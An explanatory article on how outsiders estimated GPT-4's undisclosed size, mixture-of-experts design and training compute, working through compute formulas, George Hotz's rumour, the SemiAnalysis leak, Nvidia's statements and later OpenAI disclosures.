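# How outsiders estimated GPT-4's withheld size, architecture and training compute

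## What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 and what there was to estimate

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, released it in March 2023 without saying how big it was or how much computing went into training it. In the accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or the training method. People outside OpenAI soon began estimating the missing details.

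OpenAI's paper gave outsiders a little information. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design that nearly all language models share. OpenAI trained it on a mix of public text and text licensed from other companies, then tuned it using human feedback on its answers. The paper also reports compute, but only in relative terms. OpenAI had trained a series of much smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used them to predict how well GPT-4 would guess the next word in the company's own code. The chart of this result shows each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could have calculated GPT-4's total if the paper had given the absolute compute for any one of the smaller models.

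Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told two journalists that week that OpenAI had withheld the details mainly because of competition and less because of safety. In Vincent's interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time, and many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to matter more later, once models could easily do a great deal of harm. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reports that he also told Fortune that OpenAI mainly wanted to stop rivals from quickly copying its work, and that safety was a reason for the future. The technical report lists both reasons without ranking them.

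Vincent also raised a motive that the report leaves out, fear of copyright suits over the training data. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Fear of lawsuits might well explain why OpenAI withheld details of the data, but it would hardly explain why the company also withheld the model's size.

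OpenAI promised in 2015, when it was founded, to collaborate freely, but Sutskever now called that early openness a plain mistake. Critics told Vincent that secrecy made it harder to know where the model would fail and how to fix it, and Sutskever acknowledged that outside study of models had merit. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reports that Altman, the chief executive, later criticised the company's record on openness while answering questions on Reddit and favoured publishing more research.

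### Counting the operations

Three years earlier, OpenAI had published for GPT-3 most of the details it withheld for GPT-4. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The paper also gives the number of layers, the learning rate, the type of chip (Nvidia's V100) and the amount of training text, 300 billion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The total includes repeats, because GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, but on less than half of its filtered web pages. So even a full list of the text a company collected would not establish how much text the model was trained on.

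From the two headline numbers anyone can work out roughly how much computing the training took. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, another four FLOP. That makes six per parameter per token, the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

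training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3 this comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, but they used the same formula with a less rounded parameter count of 174.6 billion, so the agreement only checks the arithmetic.

The rule omits some of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. For a network of GPT-3's shape, the missing part is under 2 per cent of the total, which hardly matters when the other inputs are guesses. Training compute, as people usually quote it, also deliberately leaves out a larger amount because it covers only the final training run. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that developers often need many attempts before that run.

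### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token, which is true of a dense model such as GPT-3. In a mixture of experts (MoE), most layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. An MoE model's total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters are only those used to process a single token. The formula should count only the active parameters.

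Treating a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model as dense can make an estimate of its training compute far too high. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion total parameters and 23.4 billion active ones. Each of Beam's 49 MoE layers has 256 experts, and a token uses eight of them per layer. Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who knew only the total size and assumed Beam was dense would estimate 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twenty times too much.

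Outsiders also can't calculate one size from the other, because the ratio between them varies. Except for GPT-3's, the figures below come from Reflection AI's comparisons of Beam with other open models.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Total ÷ active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 | 175 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 55 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 | 40 | 19 |
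| Beam | 501.3 | 23.4 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 |

Nemotron 3 Ultra and Beam are close in total size, yet Nemotron uses more than twice as many parameters on each token.

These models are all much newer than GPT-4, but Google had already built several with the same design by 2021. One of them, Switch Transformer, had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, and Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at about a quarter of GPT-3's. OpenAI could have chosen either design for GPT-4. Even a correct report that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters would therefore have left its training compute uncertain by a factor of ten or more if it left out the design.

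### Working from the hardware

It is also possible to reach training compute without knowing anything about the model, by starting from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is easy to find because manufacturers publish it. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip in the years before GPT-4's release, can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second in the kind of arithmetic used for training, the value that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses. No training run reaches this peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the tokens processed per second times the FLOP that each token requires, divided by the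 peak.

The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, describes both methods in *Estimation*. It gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large runs, and prefers to count operations where it can because the hardware method so often requires guessing the utilisation.

Such a guess would have been too high for GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues report that it trained on 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days, with each chip averaging 24.6 trillion FLOP per second against a peak of 125 trillion, a utilisation of just under 20 per cent. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days but assumed 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would have estimated between 4.8 and 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one and a half to two and a half times the published figure. Utilisation can also be low on newer hardware. Reflection AI reports 21 per cent for Beam, on 2026 equipment.

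With the true utilisation, the hardware calculation for GPT-3 gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, but this probably isn't independent confirmation of the figure that Brown and colleagues had published. OpenAI gave Patterson and colleagues the chips' speed and the total FLOP, but the length of the run is not on their list of things OpenAI measured. Dividing the total by the combined speed of 10,000 chips gives 14.8 days, so the run length may have been calculated from the published total.

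The two formulas must agree when all their inputs are right, because the definition of utilisation counts the operations each token needs. If a leaked parameter count, token count, number of chips and number of days give two results that are far apart, at least one of the inputs is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because anyone who knows the formulas can make up numbers that fit.

### What outsiders could see

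Outsiders could see almost none of these inputs. OpenAI sold GPT-4 to ChatGPT subscribers and businesses, so customers knew its price and could time its replies and test its answers. Each of these has some connection with size, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run and tends to be slower, and more training compute generally produces better answers.

The connections are loose, however. A price includes whatever profit or loss the seller decides to take. Speed depends heavily on how the seller runs the model. In tests by Reflection AI, the speed of a single model, Beam, varied nearly eightfold, from 28 to 217 tokens per second for each user, depending on the number of chips, the precision of the arithmetic and how many sessions were running at once.

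GPT-4's answers are the richest evidence, and OpenAI published plenty of scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 and 70.0 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. With enough scores from models of known compute, outsiders can estimate the compute of a model for which it is undisclosed, though Epoch AI warns that the relationship weakens when models differ in data or training. The relationship between scores and parameter counts can disappear altogether. In Reflection AI's published comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 16 billion active parameters, beats Kimi K3, with 104 billion, by 74.2 to 68.0 on a software-engineering test, but loses to it by 39.1 to 46.9 on a set of expert-level questions.

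OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki told Kahn that GPT-4's greater size and larger amount of training data seemed to be part of the reason for its better accuracy. This confirmed that GPT-4 was bigger than its predecessors, but he did not say by how much.

Only an insider could supply the rest: the parameter count, the choice between a dense and an MoE design, the number of experts and how many of them each token used, the training tokens including repeats, the chips, the length of the run and the utilisation. The formulas need at least some of these as inputs. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, estimates GPT-3's training time and carbon footprint in only a few lines. According to a footnote evidently added later, the same calculation was impossible for GPT-4 because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training.

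Missing one such fact can ruin an otherwise careful estimate. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, describe how outside researchers estimated the energy used by an automated search for better network designs that Google had run. The outsiders did not know that the search used small trial tasks, so they assumed full-size ones. Their energy figure was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and their emissions figure was 88 times too high for Google's more efficient data centres.

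Specific numbers for GPT-4 therefore had to come from OpenAI, directly or by hearsay. The programmer George Hotz was repeating what he had heard when he described the model as eight models of 220 billion parameters each. The research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller breakdown in July 2023 but named no sources. Epoch AI explains its methods, but it also bases its compute estimate on secondhand reports, which allow a rough guess at the hardware and the length of the training run.

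## George Hotz's claim that GPT-4 was eight models of 220 billion parameters

Figures for GPT-4's size circulated well before OpenAI released it, and the best-known one was almost certainly far too high. In August 2021 Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* quoted Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." Feldman seemed a good source because his company had talked to OpenAI's engineers and Sam Altman was an investor in it, but he also had a commercial interest in a high figure. Cerebras was announcing a cluster of chips that could run a network of 120 trillion parameters, when the largest models had about one trillion, and he admitted that nobody had yet built a model of that size.

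Soon afterwards, at an online meetup, Altman contradicted the figure of 100 trillion parameters. The only record was an attendee's summary, which was deleted at Altman's request, but The Decoder's *OpenAI* preserves its main points. According to the summary, GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3, though it would need much more computing, and it would handle only text. The finished GPT-4 also accepts images, so either the attendee misheard or OpenAI changed its plans. Either way, this report of the chief executive's remarks was a poor guide to the released model.

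The 100 trillion figure kept circulating. A viral tweet repeated it in January 2023, and Altman called it "complete bullshit" in an interview that Futurism reported. Ilya Sutskever posted a parody of the popular chart that showed a giant GPT-4 beside a tiny GPT-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Two months later Altman joked about the number on Lex Fridman's podcast, and Fridman admitted that the chart came from his own talk. He had been comparing language models with the human brain, which by common estimates has around 100 trillion connections, and had said "GPT-4" when he meant some later GPT, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. Fridman gave the talk when GPT-3 came out, a year before Feldman's interview, so Feldman may have picked up a version of the same comparison.

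Better-placed reporters at Semafor gave a smaller figure. On 24 March 2023, *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) stated, without giving a source, that GPT-4 "has 1 trillion parameters". The number deserves some weight because Semafor had already broken two true stories about OpenAI and Microsoft that year. The Decoder attributed the figure to eight anonymous sources, but the eight people Semafor mentions were described as familiar with the inside story of the falling-out between Musk and Altman.

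### What Hotz said

George Hotz became known as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. He later founded the driver-assistance company Comma.ai and then tiny corp, which develops software and computers for running neural networks. He has never been an OpenAI employee. His hour on the Latent Space podcast, published on 20 June 2023, was mostly about tiny corp, and GPT-4 came up in passing during a discussion of large training clusters.

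In the transcript of Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, Hotz said he knew less about how GPT-4 was trained, but knew "some rough numbers on the weights and stuff". When a host asked "A trillion parameters?", he answered that GPT-4 had "220 billion in each head" and was "an eight-way mixture model". He said OpenAI had trained the same model eight times, had "some little trick", and did 16 inferences. He didn't explain the trick or the 16. He said OpenAI turned to a mixture because it could not make a model bigger than 220 billion parameters and was getting diminishing returns from longer training.

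Hotz named no source, and the hosts did not ask for one. In their introduction, they ask listeners not to obsess over the GPT-4 discussion, "as it is mostly rumor".

One of the hosts had just said, also without giving a source, that GPT-4's training compute was "100 person years". Hotz neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. A "person" is Hotz's unit for 20 quadrillion FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 64 A100 chips. A hundred years at that speed comes to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the host was counting chips at their peak speed, typical utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent would reduce the total to between 1.9 and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

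Soon afterwards, Hotz worded the claim differently on Fridman's podcast. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he said that GPT-4 had 220 billion parameters and was a "16 way mixture model with eight sets of weights". When Fridman jokingly asked how he got the information, Hotz made a much bolder statement than "rough numbers". He replied that everyone at OpenAI knew it was true, without explaining how he knew.

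Both versions of Hotz's claim include the numbers 220 billion, eight and 16, but the 16 refers to different things. In the first interview it is the number of times the model runs, and in the second it is the number of ways in the mixture. Taken literally, the first version is hard to believe, because 16 passes through a 220-billion-parameter model would take about twenty times as much computing per token as GPT-3. SemiAnalysis later reported 16 experts, so Hotz may have been passing on a real detail that he had not fully understood. Or he may have had it wrong from the start.

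### Eight times 220 billion

Hotz did not give a total in either interview, but others immediately calculated one. Weights & Biases' *AI Expert Speculates on GPT 4 Architecture*, dated the next day, gives 8 × 220 billion = 1.76 trillion parameters, which became the standard figure. The blogger Rickard did the same multiplication but got "about 1.2 trillion".

Multiplying eight by 220 billion gives the correct total only if GPT-4 consists of eight complete models that share no parameters. The experts in a mixture of experts normally do share some. The online explainer *Got You* describes a design that replaces only the feed-forward part of a Transformer layer, the block after attention, with several experts. All the experts share the attention part, so a correct count includes it once.

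How much this matters depends on the shape of the layers. In GPT-3 about a third of each layer's parameters belong to attention and two thirds to the feed-forward block. Suppose GPT-4 had the same proportions, and that 220 billion was the size of the model as seen by a token that uses one expert per layer. Then about 73 billion parameters would be common to every token, and each expert would add about 147 billion:

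total parameters ≈ 73 + 8 × 147 ≈ 1,250 billion

That is close to Rickard's figure, though he seems to have reached it by a slip.

The sum could also be too low. The phrase "in each head" is odd, since a head in a Transformer is normally part of the attention step, not an expert. If Hotz's informant meant that each set of experts had 220 billion parameters excluding the shared part, the shared parameters must be added to the sum. The table shows both possibilities, calculated with the same proportions, alongside the literal reading.

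| What "eight times 220 billion" might mean | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight separate models, all run on every token | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| Eight separate models, one run on each token | 1,760 | 220 |
| Shared attention included in the 220, one expert per layer | 1,250 | 220 |
| Shared attention included in the 220, two experts per layer | 1,250 | 370 |
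| Shared attention on top of the 220, two experts per layer | 1,870 | 550 |

The totals differ by a factor of one and a half, which is tolerable for a rumour, but the active parameters differ by a factor of eight, and training compute depends on active parameters. Hotz also didn't give the number of training tokens. So even if his claim was true, nobody could have calculated GPT-4's training compute from it.

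Hotz's remark that OpenAI would "just train the same model eight times" describes an ensemble, which combines the answers of separately trained models, rather than a mixture of experts. Training eight models separately would take eight times the compute of training one. In a mixture of experts, the router and the experts learn together in a single training run, and each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends to it. The router also selects experts anew at every layer. A token may pass through the third expert in one layer and the seventh in the next, so the experts do not form eight smaller language models.

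Hotz told Latent Space that anyone could "spend eight times the money" and get what OpenAI had. That would be true of an ensemble, but a mixture of experts is designed to avoid the eightfold expense. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, was far bigger than GPT-3 but took much less computing to train.

Hotz may have been speaking loosely, and he was certainly being dismissive. Developers can also train several models separately on different material and join them afterwards, and one of the supposed confirmations suggests that GPT-4 was built this way.

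### One rumour or several

On the day the podcast came out, Soumith Chintala, who co-founded the machine-learning framework PyTorch at Meta, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same". The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reproduces the tweet. Chintala guessed that such information is "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". His version had eight experts of 220 billion parameters, "trained with different data/task distributions", and "16-iter inference".

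Hotz did not mention different data, and that detail fits badly with training the same model eight times. So Chintala had probably heard a version of the story somewhere other than the podcast, which means it was already going round among researchers.

That is much stronger evidence of how far the story had spread than of whether it was true. Suppose a well-connected researcher is four times as likely to hear a story like this if it is true as if it is false. Reports from two researchers with separate informants inside OpenAI would then multiply the odds that it is true by sixteen. If both heard it through the same chain of people, their reports would multiply the odds by only four, and more colleagues repeating it from that chain would not raise them further.

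The details suggest that Hotz and Chintala were both repeating the same rumour. They give the same two round numbers, and both attach an unexplained 16 to the way the model runs. If each had learned the design from someone who worked on it, their recollections would more likely have differed, and at least one of them might have been able to explain the 16. Chintala's phrase about information being passed around also fits a single rumour. An OpenAI engineer may well have started it, in which case it could be quite accurate, but Chintala's tweet adds little evidence for Hotz's claim.

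The third name usually mentioned is Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft. He would be a better witness, because Microsoft had built GPT-4 into Bing. Barr, in *Mixture-of-Experts Explained*, calls him "as close as you can get to GPT-4 without working at OpenAI". He is supposed to have hinted at the design on 19 June, the day before the podcast. But The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that treats the story as plausible, says he never confirmed it explicitly. A hint that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts would not reveal whether there were eight experts or how large they were.

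Altman had come close to hinting at this design in public at an MIT event in April 2023, when he said that the era of "giant models" was ending. In Fortune's (2023) summary, he reasoned that greater capability was what mattered and that it could come from several smaller models working together. His remarks make a mixture more believable, but an outsider who had followed them and Google's earlier models could also have guessed the design, though not the numbers, without a leak.

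Later retellings made the evidence look stronger than it was. KDnuggets' *GPT-4* (2023), titled "The Secret is Out", repeats the newsletter's sequence of Hotz, Chintala and Parakhin almost word for word. The Decoder took Chintala's "might have heard" as a sign that experts thought the information was very likely true. In *airoboros LMoE*, Willison (2023) more cautiously wrote "strongly rumoured" and "maybe 8?", but he described each model as having "a different specialty", which is closer to Chintala's version than to Hotz's.

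Separate rumours also got mixed together. Thompson's *GPT-4* (2023) lists 1.76 trillion parameters and cites Semafor in a footnote, although Semafor had reported 1 trillion. The footnote uses an ellipsis to join Semafor's sentence about its eight informants to its sentence about GPT-4's size, so the informants seem to vouch for the size. Thompson also says that GPT-4 is about 5.7 times as big as GPT-3, which is correct for 1 trillion parameters, but for 1.76 trillion the ratio should be about ten.

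### Hotz's explanation of the secrecy

Hotz told Latent Space that a secretive company is "hiding something that's not that cool", and he thought this explained OpenAI's silence about GPT-4. He described the model as a little bigger than GPT-3 with an eight-way mixture added, and called mixtures "what you do when you're out of ideas". Outsiders, he said, assume instead that the secrecy hides a remarkable trillion-parameter model.

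On Fridman's podcast, Hotz said he had no objection to a company keeping its weights closed, since the weights are the product, though he thought it would be polite to publish the architecture. But he rejected safety as a reason for hiding the number of parameters. He accused OpenAI of having used safety to generate hype for GPT-2, its 2019 model, which looked laughably weak by 2023. Sutskever had already conceded in March that competition was the main reason for the silence about GPT-4, so he and Hotz disagreed less on this point than Hotz's tone suggests.

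Hotz's "not that cool" theory assumes that his description of GPT-4 was right and that the design was the main thing OpenAI was hiding. Altman told Fridman that GPT-4's improvement came from hundreds of small gains in data, training and architecture, some of them "a pretty big secret in some sense". Altman had a strong incentive to say this, but Hotz himself told Latent Space that tricks of this kind "give you so much", and a count of experts and parameters doesn't show whether OpenAI had found any.

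Even if both conditions held, keeping the design from competitors would be a more obvious motive than embarrassment, because they could quickly copy an unremarkable design once they knew that it worked very well. Hotz's judgement of the design also looks weaker now, because companies with plenty of ideas and money later adopted it. All the 2026 models compared with GPT-3 earlier are mixtures of experts.

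## The SemiAnalysis report of July 2023 and later statements that bear on it

On 10 July 2023, three weeks after Hotz's podcast interview, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published a far more detailed account of GPT-4. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources", but they named none of them in the introduction. Only the introduction was free to read, and the figures were behind a paywall.

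They did not stay there for long. The next day The Decoder reported that the details had leaked on Twitter and Pastebin. The fullest version was a long series of tweets by Yam Peleg, a machine-learning developer. The tweets have since disappeared, but Thompson preserves the text on his GPT-4 page. These are the main figures:

| Feature | Reported figure |
| --- | --- |
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion |
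| Layers | 120 |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each |
| Experts used per token | 2 |
| Shared attention parameters | about 55 billion |
| Training tokens, including repeats | about 13 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware | about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days |
| Utilisation | 32 to 36 per cent |
| Cost of the run | about $63 million |

Peleg mixed SemiAnalysis's findings with his own opinions, and it is not always clear which is which. Retelling the leak also introduced errors. Thompson's one-line summary lists 15 experts of 120 billion parameters each, but the text below it lists 16 experts of 111 billion each. In that text, 15 is the number of groups of chips that held successive parts of the model, and 120 is the number of layers.

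SemiAnalysis may have known something about GPT-4 before its release. Seven weeks earlier, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) promised subscribers a discussion of new techniques, including specific ones that OpenAI would use in GPT-4. Patel and Wong later wrote that this article had revealed the architecture at a high level. The free part argues only that dense models were becoming too expensive. It puts the cost of training one at about $300 million for a trillion parameters and $30 billion for ten trillion. A correct description of the architecture in January would suggest that Patel had a source, but only subscribers can read that part, and a good analyst could have guessed from the costs alone that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts.

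### Checking the figures against each other

The parameter counts are consistent with one another. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each make 1,776 billion, and the 55 billion shared parameters bring the total to 1,831 billion. A token that passes through two experts in each layer uses 277 billion parameters (2 × 111 + 55), about 15 per cent of the model.

The leaked figures also suggest where Hotz's numbers came from. Two experts have 222 billion parameters between them, and sixteen experts make eight such pairs. Someone who heard that each token used 220 billion expert parameters, an eighth of the total, could easily have misreported this as eight models of 220 billion. The leak contradicts Hotz on both the number of experts and their size, although The Decoder took it as confirming most of what he had said.

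With the active parameters known, both formulas for training compute can be tried:

| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations, active parameters | 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion | 2.16 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware | 25,000 × 312 trillion per second × 95 days × 34% | 2.18 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations, total parameters (wrong for an MoE model) | 6 × 1,831 billion × 13 trillion | 1.43 × 10²⁶ |

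The hardware figures could not be right for a dense model of this size trained on this many tokens. At 34 per cent utilisation, 25,000 A100s would need about 620 days to perform 1.43 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at peak speed, they would need seven months.

The close agreement between the first two rows is much weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody probably calculated the utilisation from the other figures. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives 32 per cent for 100 days and 35 per cent for 90 days, almost exactly the ends of the reported range for utilisation. If the utilisation was calculated this way, the two methods would agree whether or not the figures were true. Utilisation of 32 to 36 per cent is ordinary for a large run, although Peleg calls it low and blames "an absurd number of failures" that forced restarts, which sounds like inside knowledge.

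The check still has some value, because the implied utilisation could have been implausible. With twice as many tokens it would have been 64 to 71 per cent, above the ceiling of about 60 per cent that Patel gave for A100s in January. With half as many it would have been below even GPT-3's 20 per cent. A large error in one figure alone is therefore unlikely, but errors in several figures could cancel out.

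SemiAnalysis later lowered its chip count by a fifth. In an article about clusters of 100,000 chips, it again gave 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 90 to 100 days, but on about 20,000 A100s, which implies a utilisation of 40 to 44 per cent. Because the compute figure stayed the same when the chip count fell, SemiAnalysis probably calculated it from the parameter and token counts, so the hardware figures lend it little support.

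The hardware figures seem to have been circulating before SemiAnalysis published them. On Hotz's podcast in June, a host had put GPT-4's training compute at 100 "person years", where a "person" is Hotz's unit for about 64 A100s. That is about 6,400 chips running for a year, or 25,000 for 93 days. The match with SemiAnalysis's figures is probably not a coincidence, and some of its "many sources" may have been repeating the same story.

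The $63 million is also a calculation, based on a price of $1 per chip per hour. At that price, 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days cost $54 to 60 million, slightly less than reported. At the $1.50 Patel had used in January, they would cost $81 to 90 million. All these figures cover only the chip time for one run. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, which starts from reports of OpenAI's total spending, arrives at half a billion dollars.

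The reported expert and attention parameters are in a ratio of two to one, as in GPT-3, which fits badly with Peleg's statement that GPT-4 used multi-query attention. In this design, all the attention heads share one set of keys and values, the data they use to look up earlier tokens. This roughly halves the attention parameters, so in a layer of otherwise standard shape the ratio should be about four to one. OpenAI may have chosen unusual proportions, or somebody may have filled in the figure of 55 billion attention parameters by assuming GPT-3's proportions.

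### The argument from reading speed

Patel and Wong also made an argument that readers can check without trusting any source. People read about 250 words a minute, and the fastest about 1,000, so a chatbot has to produce roughly 8 to 33 tokens per second to keep up. For each token, the chips must fetch from memory every parameter that the token uses. In a dense model with a trillion parameters, at the usual two bytes each, that is 2 trillion bytes per token.

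An H100, Nvidia's newest chip at the time, can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A server with eight of them could therefore produce at most 13 tokens per second, or only about 7 if overheads doubled the time, as Patel and Wong assumed. They put the practical limit for such a server at around 300 billion parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older A100s, for 6 cents per 1,000 tokens. They concluded that GPT-4 was sparse, meaning each token used only some of its parameters.

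The leaked figures pass this test. With 277 billion active parameters, generating each token requires reading about 550 billion bytes. Eight A100s can together read about 16 trillion bytes per second, enough for 29 tokens per second, or 14 after the same allowance for overheads. According to Peleg, OpenAI used 128 chips, arranged in sixteen groups of eight that process each token in turn. The extra groups add memory to store the model but don't make it faster for any one user.

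But speed alone does not show that GPT-4 was sparse, because a dense model with 250 billion parameters would have run about as fast. The conclusion follows only if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, and that claim came from the unnamed sources. The number of experts can't be inferred from speed either, since 8, 16 or 128 would fit the observed speed equally well if the number of active parameters were the same.

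Patel and Wong wrote that a dense trillion-parameter model "mathematically cannot" reach the required speed, but this is true only of a server like the one they describe. NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* includes layouts that split every layer across 64 chips, which combines the chips' memory speeds but needs very fast connections between the chips. Developers can also store parameters in fewer bytes, as Meta did in 2024 so that Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, could run on a single server with eight H100s.

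Sparsity also helps less when many people use the model at once. A server normally processes requests in batches so that it can fetch each parameter once for the whole batch. In a mixture of experts, different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router chose at random, sixteen users would together need about 88 per cent of the experts in each layer, so the server would save a great deal of arithmetic but still have to fetch most of the model. This may partly explain why, in Peleg's account, GPT-4 cost three times as much to run as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, although it had only 1.6 times as many active parameters.

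### What Nvidia's chief executive said

The best-known apparent confirmation came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, at the company's conference in March 2024. According to Chiang's transcript in *Think in Context*, Huang said that OpenAI's latest model has "approximately 1.8 trillion parameters" and needed "several trillion tokens" of training data. He introduced his calculation as "CEO math", multiplied the two numbers to get "30 40 50 billion quadrillion" operations, and continued with 30 billion quadrillion, or 3 × 10²⁵. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* also reports this last number, which is about 40 per cent more than SemiAnalysis's figure.

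Later in the keynote he said that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter GPT model had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 A100-generation chips. He said it would take about 8,000 H100s and 90 days.

Nvidia could have known some of this, since it made the chips and Huang had personally delivered an early AI computer to OpenAI in 2016. But Nvidia could learn only the number of chips from sales records, not the number of parameters, and "apparently" would be an odd choice of word if Huang had first-hand information. His chip numbers also resemble the leak's, which had 25,000 A100s for the original run and 8,192 H100s for a repeat, though the leak's repeat run was shorter, at 55 days. If Nvidia did know a customer's secret design, Huang would have had good reason not to announce it on stage, but he could safely repeat a figure that had been in the press for eight months.

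His figures also varied. At the Computex trade show in June, according to Chiang's transcript, he said GPT-4 had 2 trillion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days* gives the parameter count from the same presentation as 1.8 trillion. With 8 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion, the training compute would be almost 40 per cent lower.

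Nvidia's engineers use a "GPT 1.8T MoE" with 16 experts as their example in the article on running large models. This matches the leaked design, but they do not mention GPT-4 or say where they got the design. They may simply have wanted a realistic test case. Huang and his engineers would probably have avoided a figure they knew to be badly wrong, so their use of it is slight evidence for the figure, but it hardly counts as a second source.

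By then some journalists had stopped treating the design as a rumour. The Decoder's *Nvidia Blackwell GPU can run GPT-4 level models up to 30x faster*, written after the March conference, cites GPT-4 as an example of a mixture of experts without qualification.

### OpenAI's own disclosures

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with their weights and a description of their architecture. Both are mixtures of experts (MoE). OpenAI reports 128 experts per MoE layer in the larger model and 32 in the smaller, and the expert layers hold over 90 per cent of the parameters. The release shows that OpenAI was using the design by 2025, but it is weak evidence about 2022, because by 2025 almost everyone was using it. Digital Watch's *NVIDIA platform lifts leading MoE models* lists DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 among the leading open models built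 this way.

OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-4's size or training compute since then. In August 2026, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* still described 1.8 trillion parameters as an estimate. It also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had reposted a message that GPT-4 finished training on 8 August 2022. If so, a run of 90 to 100 days would have begun between 30 April and 10 May, but we can't use this to test the leak because the actual starting date is unknown.

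Two large court cases have revealed much about OpenAI, but neither depends on the size of GPT-4. The trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman in spring 2026 dealt largely with the company's early days, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that closing arguments followed two weeks of testimony on OpenAI's growth and the founders' falling-out. The writers and publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement are more concerned with how it trained its models. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main question in that case is whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and that the judge had yet to decide it in November 2026.

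### Whether GPT-4 was easy to copy

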